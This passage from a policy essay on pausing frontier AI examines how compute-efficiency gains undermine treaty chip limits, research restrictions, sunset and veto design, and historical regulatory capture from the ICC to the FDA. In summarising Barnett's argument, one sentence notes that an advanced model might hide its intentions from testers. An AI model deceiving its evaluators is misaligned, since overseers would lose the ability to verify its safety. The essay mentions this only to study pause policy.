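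This protection weakens as researchers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the number of chips needed to do the same job in four years would fall from 16 to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and one after about 2.5 years. By the treaty's figures, a single H100 cost roughly $31,000 in 2025, and governments would monitor only sales above the capacity of one H100. Someone could then buy a dangerous amount of computing power without being monitored.

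The assumption of a threefold fall comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) restates the study's finding that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, with a range from 1.8 to 6.3.

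Newer estimates are mostly higher. A month after publishing the treaty, MIRI's own governance team looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and estimated in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) that the compute needed to match an earlier model's capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. For the following year it expected a factor of about 20, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. This "catch-up" rate is the relevant measure for a pause, because someone who broke the rules in secret could copy methods that had already worked.

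Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. It warns that the evidence is poor, because companies often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models and found a median of about 10 times, but the comparisons ranged from 2 to 400, and the paper calls the method "quite unreliable".

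Efficiency may also improve more slowly on small clusters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023, and that both help large training runs much more than small ones. One was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data. The other was the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer. In the paper's experiments, according to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. If that pattern holds, a cap on compute would itself slow the gains in efficiency, and a hobbyist with one chip would benefit less than the averages suggest. At 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the extrapolated improvement is 2.23 times a year. But the largest experiments used only 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, a millionth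 of the level at which the treaty bans training, so the pattern might not hold for runs near that level.

The table applies these rates to the treaty's limits. The last column gives the time until a developer could match the capability of today's banned runs with only 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, an amount that needs no approval.

| Yearly fall in training compute | Time for 16 chips to shrink to one | Time until a 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP model needs only 10<sup>22</sup> |
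|---|---|---|
| 2.23 times | 3.5 years | 5.7 years |
| 3 times | 2.5 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 1.2 years | 2.0 years |
| 20 times | 0.9 years | 1.5 years |

A drafter should plan for the possibility that the limits become outdated within two years, before the first of the treaty's three-yearly review conferences.

### Would the regulator's reach have to keep growing?

The economist Robin Hanson argues that controls on AI would have to keep expanding. Supporters of regulation usually want to cover only a few frontier companies, which are easy to identify. But as powerful AI becomes cheaper, more countries and firms can afford it. To keep the same control over models of a given power, a regulator would have to extend its oversight from specialised chips and data centres to other kinds of hardware, with no obvious stopping point. Hanson adds that no clear line separates AI from other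 software. If a law covered only today's model designs, developers could switch to others, and if it covered every system that helps people do things, it could cover most software.

He also considers a rule that would cover only the most powerful models at any given time and relax as the technology advanced. This might work if stronger AI systems could restrain weaker ones. But if the rule also held back the strongest models, more developers would catch up, so the number of regulated developers would still grow.

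Hanson supports his argument with an estimate that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year. This estimate measures the cost of using AI, not the compute needed to train it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten a year, partly because of cheaper chips and competition between sellers. Without those effects, efficiency improved about threefold a year. A company can even lower the cost of use by spending more on training, if it trains a small model for longer. We therefore can't infer from the price of an answer how many people could train a dangerous model. Several of the newer estimates for training are near Hanson's figure or above it, so his argument still holds, but the speed at which training requirements are falling is much less certain.

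People who work on verification accept part of the argument. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that the amount of compute under monitoring "needs to expand (or begin large)" as efficiency improves. MIRI's limit of 16 chips is an example of beginning large. The study also notes that each year chips provide about 1.3 times as much computing per dollar as the year before, so a cluster of any given size gets cheaper.

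However, a regulator's reach will not grow if the law forbids it, as the FRONTIER Act would. If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability fell to a third each year, developers could match the weakest model the law covers today with about a tenth of the compute after two years, and the law would no longer apply to them. A legislature therefore has to choose between giving officials wider reach and leaving dangerous models uncovered. Hanson's argument shows what an effective long pause would require, but legislators may prefer a less effective one.

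### Restricting research as well

MIRI proposes limiting research to slow algorithmic improvement. Scher and colleagues write that without these limits, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor all these computers and think trying would be morally undesirable. They also worry about sudden advances. The transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of normal progress, and an entirely different approach to AI might not need large numbers of chips.

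The treaty would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict methods for training across scattered sites that inspectors do not monitor, and work on better AI chips. A research division of the Coalition Technical Body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must ban. For banned topics, countries would have to prevent funding, teaching and publication as well as experiments.

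If the restrictions worked, the number of computers under regulation could grow much more slowly. For example, if they cut the yearly improvement from 3 times to 1.5 times, going from 16 chips to one would take almost seven years instead of 2.5. But officials would gain more power over what people may study and say. An inspector can check a chip limit by counting, while an official deciding whether an idea would "materially advance toward" superintelligence has to predict what other researchers might do with it.

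Suppose a Larkfield engineer finds a way to train a tumour-detection model with half the usual data. The treaty permits medical research, but the same method might make general-purpose models cheaper to train. An official would have to decide whether to let her publish it, and could reasonably decide either way. If the official refuses, outsiders may be unable to judge the decision, because a full explanation could reveal the method.

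Small changes in the definition could also affect many more people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, while about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. The research division could change the definition, subject to a veto from the council, and the Director-General could change it for 30 days in an emergency.

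Scher and colleagues point to nuclear secrecy as a precedent. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it was created unless the government released it, even when a private person had worked it out. It is still unclear whether this violates the constitutional right to free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A US law against AI research would probably face the same question, and the courts might take years to settle it.

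The restrictions would have to cover more than algorithms. Epoch AI thinks much of the recent improvement comes from better training data, including data that stronger models generate for weaker ones. The treaty's definition of training methods already includes choosing and generating data, so it could apply to people who never design an algorithm.

A pause that began today and left current models in use would also need rules about using them for AI research. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that the models of the time did not obviously seem able to speed up this research substantially, but the speed-up that Anthropic measured in April 2026 has made that judgement out of date. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controls on use would be more invasive than controls on training, which is one of their reasons for wanting to stop early.

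### Can a temporary pause become indefinite?

In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett argued that even a pause meant to be short might last indefinitely. He gave a 10 to 50 per cent chance that legal restrictions would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. Governments might pass an indefinite ban, extend a temporary one, or adopt safety rules too strict for anyone to meet.

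His main reason is that nobody knows how to prove that an advanced model is safe. A model might hide its intentions from the people testing it, so officials who demanded proof could wait for decades. A long pause might also make ending it seem more dangerous. If officials expected capabilities to jump once companies could use their newer chips, they would have a reason to extend the pause again.

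Barnett cites Germany's nuclear moratorium as an example of a temporary halt that became permanent. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Angela Merkel's government ordered the country's oldest reactors to close for three months. Those reactors never restarted, and Germany shut its last reactors in April 2023.

The history of the German moratorium supports a narrower conclusion than Barnett's. A 2002 law had already committed Germany to phasing out nuclear power, and Merkel's government had postponed the phase-out in late 2010. In mid-2011 parliament voted by a large majority to close every reactor by the end of 2022. Legislators replaced the emergency order with a permanent law that many of them had wanted for years; officials did not keep renewing the order. Still, the moratorium had changed the situation before the vote by closing the oldest reactors. In 2013 a court ruled that the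 order to close one of the plants, Biblis, had been unlawful. By then the plant had been shut for almost two years, and the new law kept it shut.

Barnett also lists moratoria that ended quickly, including the 1974 pause on some genetic engineering experiments and the 2014 pause in US funding for research that could make viruses more dangerous. Scientists replaced the first with safety guidelines they agreed on in 1975, and the US government replaced the second with a new review process in 2017. These cases are too few and too different to estimate how likely an AI pause is to end, but they suggest that a pause is more likely to end if someone has the job of writing the rules that will replace it.

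Beyond the German case, Barnett expected that some people would defend a pause for other reasons, such as fear of losing their jobs. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill that Sanders introduced in March, shows how such reasons can be written into legislation. It would stop construction of AI data centres until Congress had passed laws that required federal approval of AI products, shared the economic gains with workers, prevented data centres from raising electricity bills, and ensured that they created union jobs. One of these laws would also have to state expressly that the moratorium was over. Each goal may be worthwhile, but a group that cared about only one of them could keep the whole moratorium in place by blocking that part.

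### How vetoes protect the status quo

MIRI's treaty has unlimited duration, and none of its articles sets out when the pause should end. The Coalition Technical Body could raise the training limits if no council member used its veto, or the council could amend the treaty by consensus. Other countries can attend the review conferences and recommend amendments, but the council doesn't have to adopt them.

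A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could respond with sabotage or military force. Scher and colleagues have a good reason for these terms, since a country that left with its chips could start a race. But the terms also mean that threatening to leave puts little pressure on a council that keeps the pause for too long.

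Each additional country with a veto makes the pause harder to lift. Suppose each such country independently has a 70 per cent chance of agreeing to lift it. Two countries would both agree 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7), and five would all agree 17 per cent of the time (0.7<sup>5</sup>). With five vetoes, the pause would therefore continue in 83 per cent of cases, even though each country was more likely than not to want it lifted.

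A drafter can reverse this advantage without changing the voting rule by adding a sunset clause. The law then ends on a set date unless all the veto holders agree to renew it, so disagreement ends the pause. If each of five countries has an independent 70 per cent chance of favouring renewal, the pause has only a 17 per cent chance of surviving.

Repeated votes make the difference larger. If two countries hold vetoes over lifting a pause with no end date, the chance that at least one of three separate attempts succeeds is about 87 per cent. With five countries, it is about 42 per cent. If a sunset clause instead required three renewals, the pause would survive all three about 12 per cent of the time with two countries and less than 1 per cent of the time with five.

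Real governments do not decide independently. New evidence of danger might persuade all of them at once, making agreement more likely than these figures suggest. A government might also withhold its consent to win a concession on trade or territory, making agreement less likely. Even so, the calculation shows that a drafter should choose the voting rule and the end date together. Under simple majority voting, the five countries would approve a proposal to lift or renew the pause 84 per cent of the time, but a majority could overrule a country whose cooperation the pause needs.

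### Ways to write an ending

A sunset clause gives the strongest protection against an indefinite pause. The U.S. Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal would end its testing programme after seven years unless Congress renewed it. But legislators choose the expiry date long before they know how dangerous AI will be by then. Companies could order chips and plan training runs for that date, and their lobbyists would only need to delay renewal. In the United States, a Senate minority or a presidential veto could block renewal even if most legislators wanted to keep the pause. A short automatic extension while a renewal vote was pending would reduce the risk of the pause ending by accident, but the extension would also need a firm limit.

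With a review date, officials have to reconsider the pause, but it continues if they do nothing. A review date is the option least likely to end the pause too early, but it also protects least against a pause that lasts too long. MIRI's three-yearly conferences work this way. A review has more effect if the law requires a recorded vote and written reasons for continuing, because a court, a legislature or the public can then see which facts the decision depends on.

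Published conditions for ending a pause depend on safety rather than a fixed date. The conditions Scher and colleagues suggest in the explanation of their treaty include a record over several years of solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. As with the 2025 statement on superintelligence, somebody would still have to decide what counts as a consensus. Numerical tests would leave less to judgement, but companies could train models to pass them. Epoch AI describes this problem with ordinary benchmarks, where a model can score well without being equally good at real work. If that happened with a safety test, the pause could end too early because its conditions appeared to have been met.

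Very strict conditions for ending a pause could be hard to meet while it is in force. Hanson argues that people mostly learn to control things by working with examples, so a halt could prevent researchers from gathering the evidence they need to end it. MIRI's treaty partly addresses this by letting the Director-General authorise larger training runs for safety evaluations, subject to a veto. Researchers could also study existing models, though these may not show the problems that more capable ones would have.

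Administrative conditions, like those for ending the Sanders–Casar pause, are easier to check but have less to do with safety. Officials could meet them even if researchers had learned nothing new about controlling advanced AI. Scripps News reported that the new department would also have to be fully staffed before the pause could end. If the final bill included that condition, Congress could prolong the pause by refusing to fund the staff.

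A drafter could combine these methods. The pause might expire after three years unless a majority renewed it, while a separate scientific body reported publicly on whether developers had met the safety conditions. The limit could also rise in steps. For example, the regulator might allow training runs three times as large, wait while evaluators tested the resulting models, and then decide whether to allow another increase. This would reduce the sudden jump that Barnett feared and let officials learn from newer models before allowing much larger ones, although a single model trained too early could still cause irreversible harm.

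## How licensing agencies were captured in the past

If officials raised a limit on AI training in steps, they would have to decide at each step which companies could move to the next. American agencies have made similar decisions about trucks, airlines, reactors, aircraft and drugs. In several of these industries, companies gained influence over the officials who licensed them, though it has often been hard to prove that they did so deliberately.

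### How companies gain influence

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, because they have more reason than the public to pay attention to it. He estimated that American quotas on imported oil cost $5 billion or more a year. That was roughly $25 for each of about 205 million Americans, too little to make most people study oil policy or change their vote. The oil companies had far more at stake and could afford lobbyists. Mancur Olson had made the general point in 1965 that a small group with a lot to gain organises more easily than a large group whose members each lose a little. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, add that businesses can reward helpful politicians with campaign money, contracts and jobs for party members.

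Stigler also explained why an industry might prefer a restrictive law to money. He estimated that $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the oil industry as much as import quotas that cost the public twice that. But cash would attract new companies that wanted a share, which a licence can keep out. The largest companies do not always gain the most from such laws, because small companies have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the 1959 quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed, and the largest only 3.8 per cent.

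Companies also have information that officials need. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter describe Nolan McCarty's analysis of industries so complex that the regulator has to learn about them from the companies. Even an honest official may then write rules that favour the industry. McCarty thinks the public may still be better off with such rules than with a ban or no rules at all. Dividing the work among several agencies is a common remedy for collusion, but it could make this problem worse because each agency would have fewer experts and depend more on the companies.

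Officials may also go easy on a company that could hire them later. *Exposing The Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2024) examines the careers of about 420,000 people in top jobs at 12,869 companies. More than half of the companies had employed at least one former official of a federal executive agency. After a company hired someone who had left an agency within the past two years, its chance of winning a contract from that agency in a given year rose by 74 to 87 per cent. Hiring people who had left earlier made no such difference. Emery and Faccio conclude that companies mostly hire former officials for their current knowledge and contacts, not to repay past favours. Companies were also more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts after hiring former officials, and the price increases they won from the government were 24 per cent larger.

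Awarding contracts differs from licensing, and studies of work closer to licensing disagree about whether lenient officials are more likely to get industry jobs. Emery and Faccio cite research showing that companies are more likely to hire patent examiners who granted them more patents. State insurance commissioners who later joined the industry had supervised it more leniently, and supervision was stricter where laws restricted such moves. However, several studies of financial and telecommunications regulators found that tough officials were more likely to get industry jobs, perhaps because toughness showed they were good at their work.

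Some officials adopt an industry's outlook without hoping for anything in return. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this "cultural capture" in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016). According to the online magazine ProMarket, he argues that regulators listen more readily to people who seem to belong to their own group, have higher status or move in the same social circles. Kwak concedes that this is hard to prove, because every decision has several possible causes and there is little data on regulators' social lives.

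### What counts as proof

Almost any regulation benefits some company, so a critic who dislikes a decision can usually find someone to accuse. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set three requirements for a convincing accusation:

- The critic has to say what the public interest required, clearly enough for others to dispute it.
- Policy must have moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted.
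- The industry must have worked for the change deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused part of it.

A motive is not enough, and neither is a profit. Carpenter and Moss accept that such a strict standard may miss some real cases.

A 1927 decision about radio shows why the industry's own actions matter in judging whether an agency was captured. The Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies for broadcasting, which protected existing stations from new competitors. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence in the historical record that the stations had tried to exert improper influence, though scholars had long treated the decision as a classic case of capture. Listeners and manufacturers had also supported it, because it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts.

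Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviewed the theory and research on capture and called the evidence on its causes and consequences "scarce". Moss and Carpenter later thought this was still broadly true, though becoming less so.

Even a captured agency may do more good than harm. Moss and Carpenter judge a regulation by its benefits minus its ordinary costs and the loss from capture. Suppose a licensing law brings benefits of $100 million a year and costs $60 million. If capture wastes another $25 million, the public still gains $15 million, and the capture is "weak". If capture wastes $50 million, the public loses $10 million and would be better off if legislators abolished or replaced the law. Moss and Carpenter call this "strong" capture and suspect that it is rare.

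Carpenter and Moss call it "corrosive capture" when companies deliberately get rules weakened, rather than using them to keep out competitors. They think this is now probably the more common form of capture.

### The Interstate Commerce Commission and trucking

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to regulate the railroads. In a letter five years later, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the law's repeal. He predicted that the Commission would increasingly share the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but as Carpenter and Moss point out, it shows only what Olney expected.

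The economist Robert Crandall believed that the 1887 law benefited the railroads from the beginning by giving them some government help in enforcing their cartels. Olney's prediction gives a drafter reason to watch how an agency's staff change over time, while Crandall's view is a reason to look for favours to the industry in the law itself.

In 1935 Congress extended the Commission's licensing to trucks that crossed state lines. A new trucking company had to show that the public needed its service, and existing carriers could object. The restrictions benefited those carriers and also the railroads, which competed with trucks for freight. Stigler reported that by around 1970 the Commission was receiving more than 5,000 applications a year for new certificates. Yet the number of licensed carriers had been falling for decades, while the freight they carried had grown immensely. Mergers may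 explain part of the fall, but there was no shortage of applicants. Stigler also saw no respectable argument that trucking needed fewer, larger companies to be efficient.

Stigler also studied the weight limits that states had placed on trucks by the early 1930s. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with trains. Using data from 48 states, he estimated this equation for four-wheel trucks:

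weight limit = 12.28 + 0.0336*T* + 0.0287*H* + 0.2641*R*

The limit is in thousands of pounds. *T* is the number of farm trucks per 1,000 agricultural workers, *H* is the average length of a railroad haul in miles, and *R* is the percentage of state highways with a good surface. If *T* and *R* are the same in two states, the equation predicts a limit about 2,900 pounds higher in the state where the average haul is 100 miles longer. Trucks competed with trains mainly over short distances, so the result fits Stigler's theory that railroads obtained strict limits where trucks threatened them.

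Carrigan and Coglianese describe another explanation, from Carpenter. States with few people might have had longer railroad hauls, and heavy trucks would have endangered fewer people there. Stigler's figures therefore can't show whether the truck weight limits came from railroad lobbying or from reasonable concern about safety.

Congress opened interstate trucking to much more competition in 1980 and abolished the Commission at the end of 1995.

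### The Civil Aeronautics Board and the airlines

From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. The airlines already flying kept their routes, and anyone else had to show that a new service would meet "public convenience and necessity". James Cannon (1975) circulated a summary of the Board's record in *Airline Regulatory Reform Legislation* while President Ford's White House was preparing a bill to reduce the Board's powers. According to the summary, the Board had not admitted one new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline) in 37 years and, with minor exceptions, had admitted no new scheduled passenger airline of any kind since 1950.

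The Board often kept airlines out without formally refusing them. In 1967 World Airways, a charter company, applied to fly passengers across the country for $75 one way, far less than the usual fare. The Board never scheduled a hearing, and after six years it dismissed the application as "stale". Applicants dismissed on procedural grounds could not challenge the decision in court. For the five years before Cannon's summary, the Board also had an unannounced policy of refusing to consider any major application for new routes.

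The Board also restricted charter flights, which might have offered a cheaper alternative. Until August 1975, a package tour by charter had to last at least seven days, include hotels in three places at least 50 miles apart, and cost at least 110 per cent of any available scheduled fare.

Airlines that flew only within California provide a useful comparison, because the Board did not control their routes or fares, although federal safety rules still applied to them. Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, concluded that the Board had allowed fares as much as 50 to 100 per cent higher than they would have been without regulation. From 1954 to 1965 the California airlines filled 71.2 per cent of their seats, while the trunk carriers filled 59.1 per cent of their coach seats. In 1965 Pacific Southwest Airlines, the largest of the California companies, provided 1.27 million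 seat-miles per employee, compared with 603,000 for the trunk carriers. (One seat flown one mile is one seat-mile.)

Texas had a similar exception. Southwest Airlines planned to fly only within the state, so it did not need the Board's permission, but lawsuits from established airlines kept it from flying until 1971.

Despite high fares and little new competition, the regulated airlines did not make consistently high profits. They could not compete on price, so they competed on service, with newer aircraft and more frequent flights. Jordan estimated that if the trunk carriers had raised the share of seats they filled by a quarter, they could have carried the same passengers with $9.8 billion worth of aircraft instead of $12.25 billion. If each aircraft had also lasted 17.5 years instead of 14, replacing the fleet would have cost $560 million a year instead of $875 million. Much of the benefit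 from high fares went to airline employees and aircraft manufacturers, so a critic who looked only at the airlines' profits could have missed how much the restrictions cost passengers. Some passengers did benefit, since the regulated airlines offered first-class seats and served many more cities.

Politicians helped overcome the public's inattention. The White House papers described the airline bill as the most visible of three transport reforms, because people paid for air travel directly. Officials planned briefings for journalists and consumer groups. The Senate also held hearings on the Board in 1975. The *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* phased out the Board's control over routes and fares, and the Board closed at the end of 1984. Carrigan and Coglianese note that this wave of deregulation was hard to reconcile with Stigler's theory, in which a well-organised industry should usually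 defeat a scattered public.

Carpenter and Moss say the Civil Aeronautics Board probably comes closest of all American cases to meeting their standard for showing capture, but they think the evidence that airlines deliberately caused its policies is incomplete. The 1938 law told the Board to protect a young industry, and officials may simply have kept doing so after the industry matured.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

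Critics of the Atomic Energy Commission thought it approved projects too easily. A 1954 law allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors if the Commission licensed them, but also made the Commission responsible for encouraging a nuclear industry. The Commission therefore needed the electricity companies and reactor manufacturers it regulated to succeed.

In 1956 the US Atomic Energy Commission let a group of companies begin building the Fermi reactor near Detroit, even though its own safety advisers had said they lacked the information to be confident that the reactor could operate safely there. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though without serious harm to the public. In the early 1970s, researchers from the Commission's laboratories publicly questioned the evidence behind its rules for emergency cooling.

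Serious reactor accidents are so rare that a careless regulator could go decades without one, so accident figures can't settle whether the Commission was too lenient. The Commission's disagreements with its own experts are better evidence, because they happened before anyone knew how the reactors would perform.

In 1974, Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing, and a separate agency for research and development. Many of the old regulatory staff moved to the NRC. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power still influenced some of the NRC's work.

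Much of this was not capture by Carpenter and Moss's definition, because Congress itself had told the Commission to promote the industry. Christopher Carrigan found a similar problem at the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill. According to Moss and Carpenter, he concluded that industry did influence the agency, but that voters and legislators had also given it conflicting goals. The legislature would have to change those goals to resolve the conflict, because stopping officials from taking industry jobs would leave them in place.

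### The Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs, but for decades it has authorised manufacturers' employees to do many of the checks. These employees often know a design better than government engineers do, and commercial flying became extremely safe while this system was in use. By the time Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, the employees doing these checks worked in a unit inside Boeing and reported to Boeing managers.

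Boeing wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which would have been expensive for airlines. It had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required the training. The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings activated MCAS on two aircraft, and both crashed, killing a total of 346 people. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about MCAS, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion.

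A company can deceive an agency without having captured it, but the FAA's dependence on Boeing for information made the deception easier. A House committee also reported in 2020 that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request.

The FAA still delegated checks to company employees after the crashes, but in December 2020 Congress required it to approve those employees and created penalties for company managers who interfere with their work.

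The FAA needed enough engineers of its own to question what Boeing told it, and managers who would support those engineers. More competition could bring down the fares that the Civil Aeronautics Board had kept high, but it would have been a poor remedy at the FAA, because a new manufacturer would also have had reasons to hurry its aircraft through certification.

### A licensor that kept more independence

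The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies can sell in the United States. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already available in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly asked for better safety data despite pressure from the company. By late 1961 doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and in 1962 Congress strengthened the agency's powers.

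Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of the FDA, argues that the agency's power comes largely from its reputation among doctors, scientists and the public. Approving a dangerous drug would damage that reputation, so officials have a reason to resist companies. Moss and Carpenter describe research by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who compared three public health agencies, including the FDA, with the federal agency that regulates gun dealers. The health agencies were more independent of the industries they regulated. They had their own scientific expertise and alliances with many different groups, and journalists and health specialists followed their decisions closely.

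The FDA's ties to the drug industry count against this favourable account. Emery and Faccio cite a study of 55 FDA reviewers who worked on cancer drugs between 2001 and 2010, in which 15 (27 per cent) later took jobs with drug companies or consulted for the industry. That figure alone doesn't show that those reviewers were lenient. Since 1992 the FDA has also charged companies fees that pay for much of its drug review.

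In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, even though its outside advisers had overwhelmingly found the evidence of benefit unconvincing. Congressional investigators later criticised how closely FDA staff had worked with the manufacturer. The case suggests that an agency's good general reputation does not guarantee that every decision it makes is sound.

Another objection is that the FDA favours large companies. Carpenter and Moss mention a study by the economist Lacy Glenn Thomas, who claimed that food and drug regulation burdened smaller firms more heavily. Carpenter has argued that large firms can have an advantage without having captured the agency. For example, officials might reasonably need less time to assess an application from a company whose work they know well. A newcomer such as Larkfield could still lose months, even if nobody intended to favour its competitors.

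Concern for reputation can also make officials too cautious. The public can identify people harmed by an approved drug much more easily than people who would have lived if a drug had arrived earlier. An agency that successfully resists companies may therefore still make poor decisions.

### Warning signs in any licensing agency

Anyone with access to an agency's records can look for the signs of capture in the table below. Each sign also has a possible innocent explanation, which investigators should check before accusing anyone.

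| Warning sign | What to examine | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Many newcomers apply but almost none get licences | Yearly applications and approvals, with newcomers counted separately | Few applicants meet a necessary safety standard |
| Applications wait for years or lapse without a decision | Filing dates, decision dates and reasons | The agency has too few staff |
| Officials follow policies they have not published | Decisions over several years, compared with the written rules | A new agency is still writing its rules |
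| Prices are much lower where the agency has no authority | Similar services inside and outside its control | The services differ in quality or cost |
| Managers overrule technical staff in a company's favour | Written objections and records of meetings with the company | The staff are being too cautious |
| The agency cannot check a company's tests itself | How many results its own staff have reproduced | The tests need rare equipment |
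| Lenient officials get jobs with the companies they regulated | Past decisions of officials who left and of those who stayed | The officials who left handled easier cases |
| The agency is responsible for the industry's growth | Its legal duties, budget and performance targets | The legislature knowingly chose to combine the two jobs |

An agency might approve 90 per cent of applications and still exclude competitors, if established companies submit nearly all of them and newcomers have given up. Counting the companies that withdrew or never applied would give a better picture. The number of former officials in industry jobs is also weak evidence of capture unless the investigator knows how they decided cases before they left.

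Records of meetings and staff advice can help show whether a company deliberately influenced an agency's decision. Suppose an agency's engineers recommend another safety test, a licence holder meets their manager, and the manager then drops the test without giving a technical reason. That sequence would be much stronger evidence of the company's influence than a high approval rate. If the agency recorded neither the meeting nor the engineers' advice, outsiders might never discover the connection.

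An investigator should check whether an agency is too strict with some companies and too lenient with others, since both can be signs of capture. For example, an agency might delay Larkfield's application for two years while accepting its largest competitor's safety tests without checking them. Looser rules for everyone would help Larkfield but leave the competitor's tests unchecked, and stricter rules for everyone could make Larkfield wait even longer.

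## Keeping AI companies and their evaluators from steering the approvals

A regulator could treat Larkfield the same as its largest competitor and still leave the competitor better off. Some of the leading AI companies' gains from a pause would come from the rules themselves, so an investigator might find no improper meetings in the agency's records.

### How a pause could protect the leaders

A pause could preserve the lead of AI companies already established when it takes effect. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which has backing from the United Arab Emirates, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), he said that in an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the strongest model today would dominate the market.

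Whether he is right depends on what the law prohibits. If it bans all training of advanced models, a six-month gap lasts as long as the pause. If it caps training at the level of the best existing model, Bellamy's institute could keep training and might catch up in about six months. A cap far below that level, like the one in MIRI's treaty, would be worst for trailing developers if the leaders could keep selling their existing models. A cap at the level of the best existing model would help trailing developers most, but it would also let more companies build the most dangerous models that exist.

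Delaying a release can also hurt the leading developers. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser whom Willison (2026) quotes, argues that developers recover much of a frontier model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. A regulator who held back a finished model would use up some of those months. A halt to everyone's training would instead let the leaders charge high prices for longer, because competitors would stop catching up.

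Approval also has costs that don't shrink for smaller companies. In an invented example, every applicant has to spend $10 million on tests, lawyers and secure computers. That is 20 per cent of annual revenue for Larkfield, which earns $50 million, and 0.02 per cent for a competitor that earns $50 billion. If Larkfield also pays $2 million a month for a data centre it can't use until approval arrives, a six-month wait costs it another $12 million. Alvaro Bedoya, who served on the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, told NPR that companies locked out of a market can either sell themselves to an incumbent or go out of business.

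A pause may also restrict open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run and modify them. Officials can order Anthropic to switch off a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall copies that thousands of people have downloaded, so a cautious official might refuse to approve any powerful open model. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reported that some American companies use open models to save money and to protect themselves in case the frontier companies start competing with them. Most of the best open models come from Chinese start-ups, which might not join a slowdown. If the United States restricted Chinese models in response, those American companies would lose much of their bargaining power.

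To agree on when to begin a joint pause, competitors would have to discuss what they are training and when they expect to finish. An executive who knows that a competitor will release nothing before summer can postpone his own release or raise prices with little risk.

Perplexity and Cohere, two smaller AI companies, raised similar objections in comments to NPR. They compete with the leading companies and have their own reasons to oppose a slowdown, but that doesn't weaken the argument that a pause would freeze the leaders' advantage. The market may be getting less competitive even without a pause. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, attributes this to the AI supply chain, the economics of developing models and the industry's belief that bigger is better. Critics can fairly blame a pause only for the concentration it adds.

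### The dispute between Sacks and Amodei

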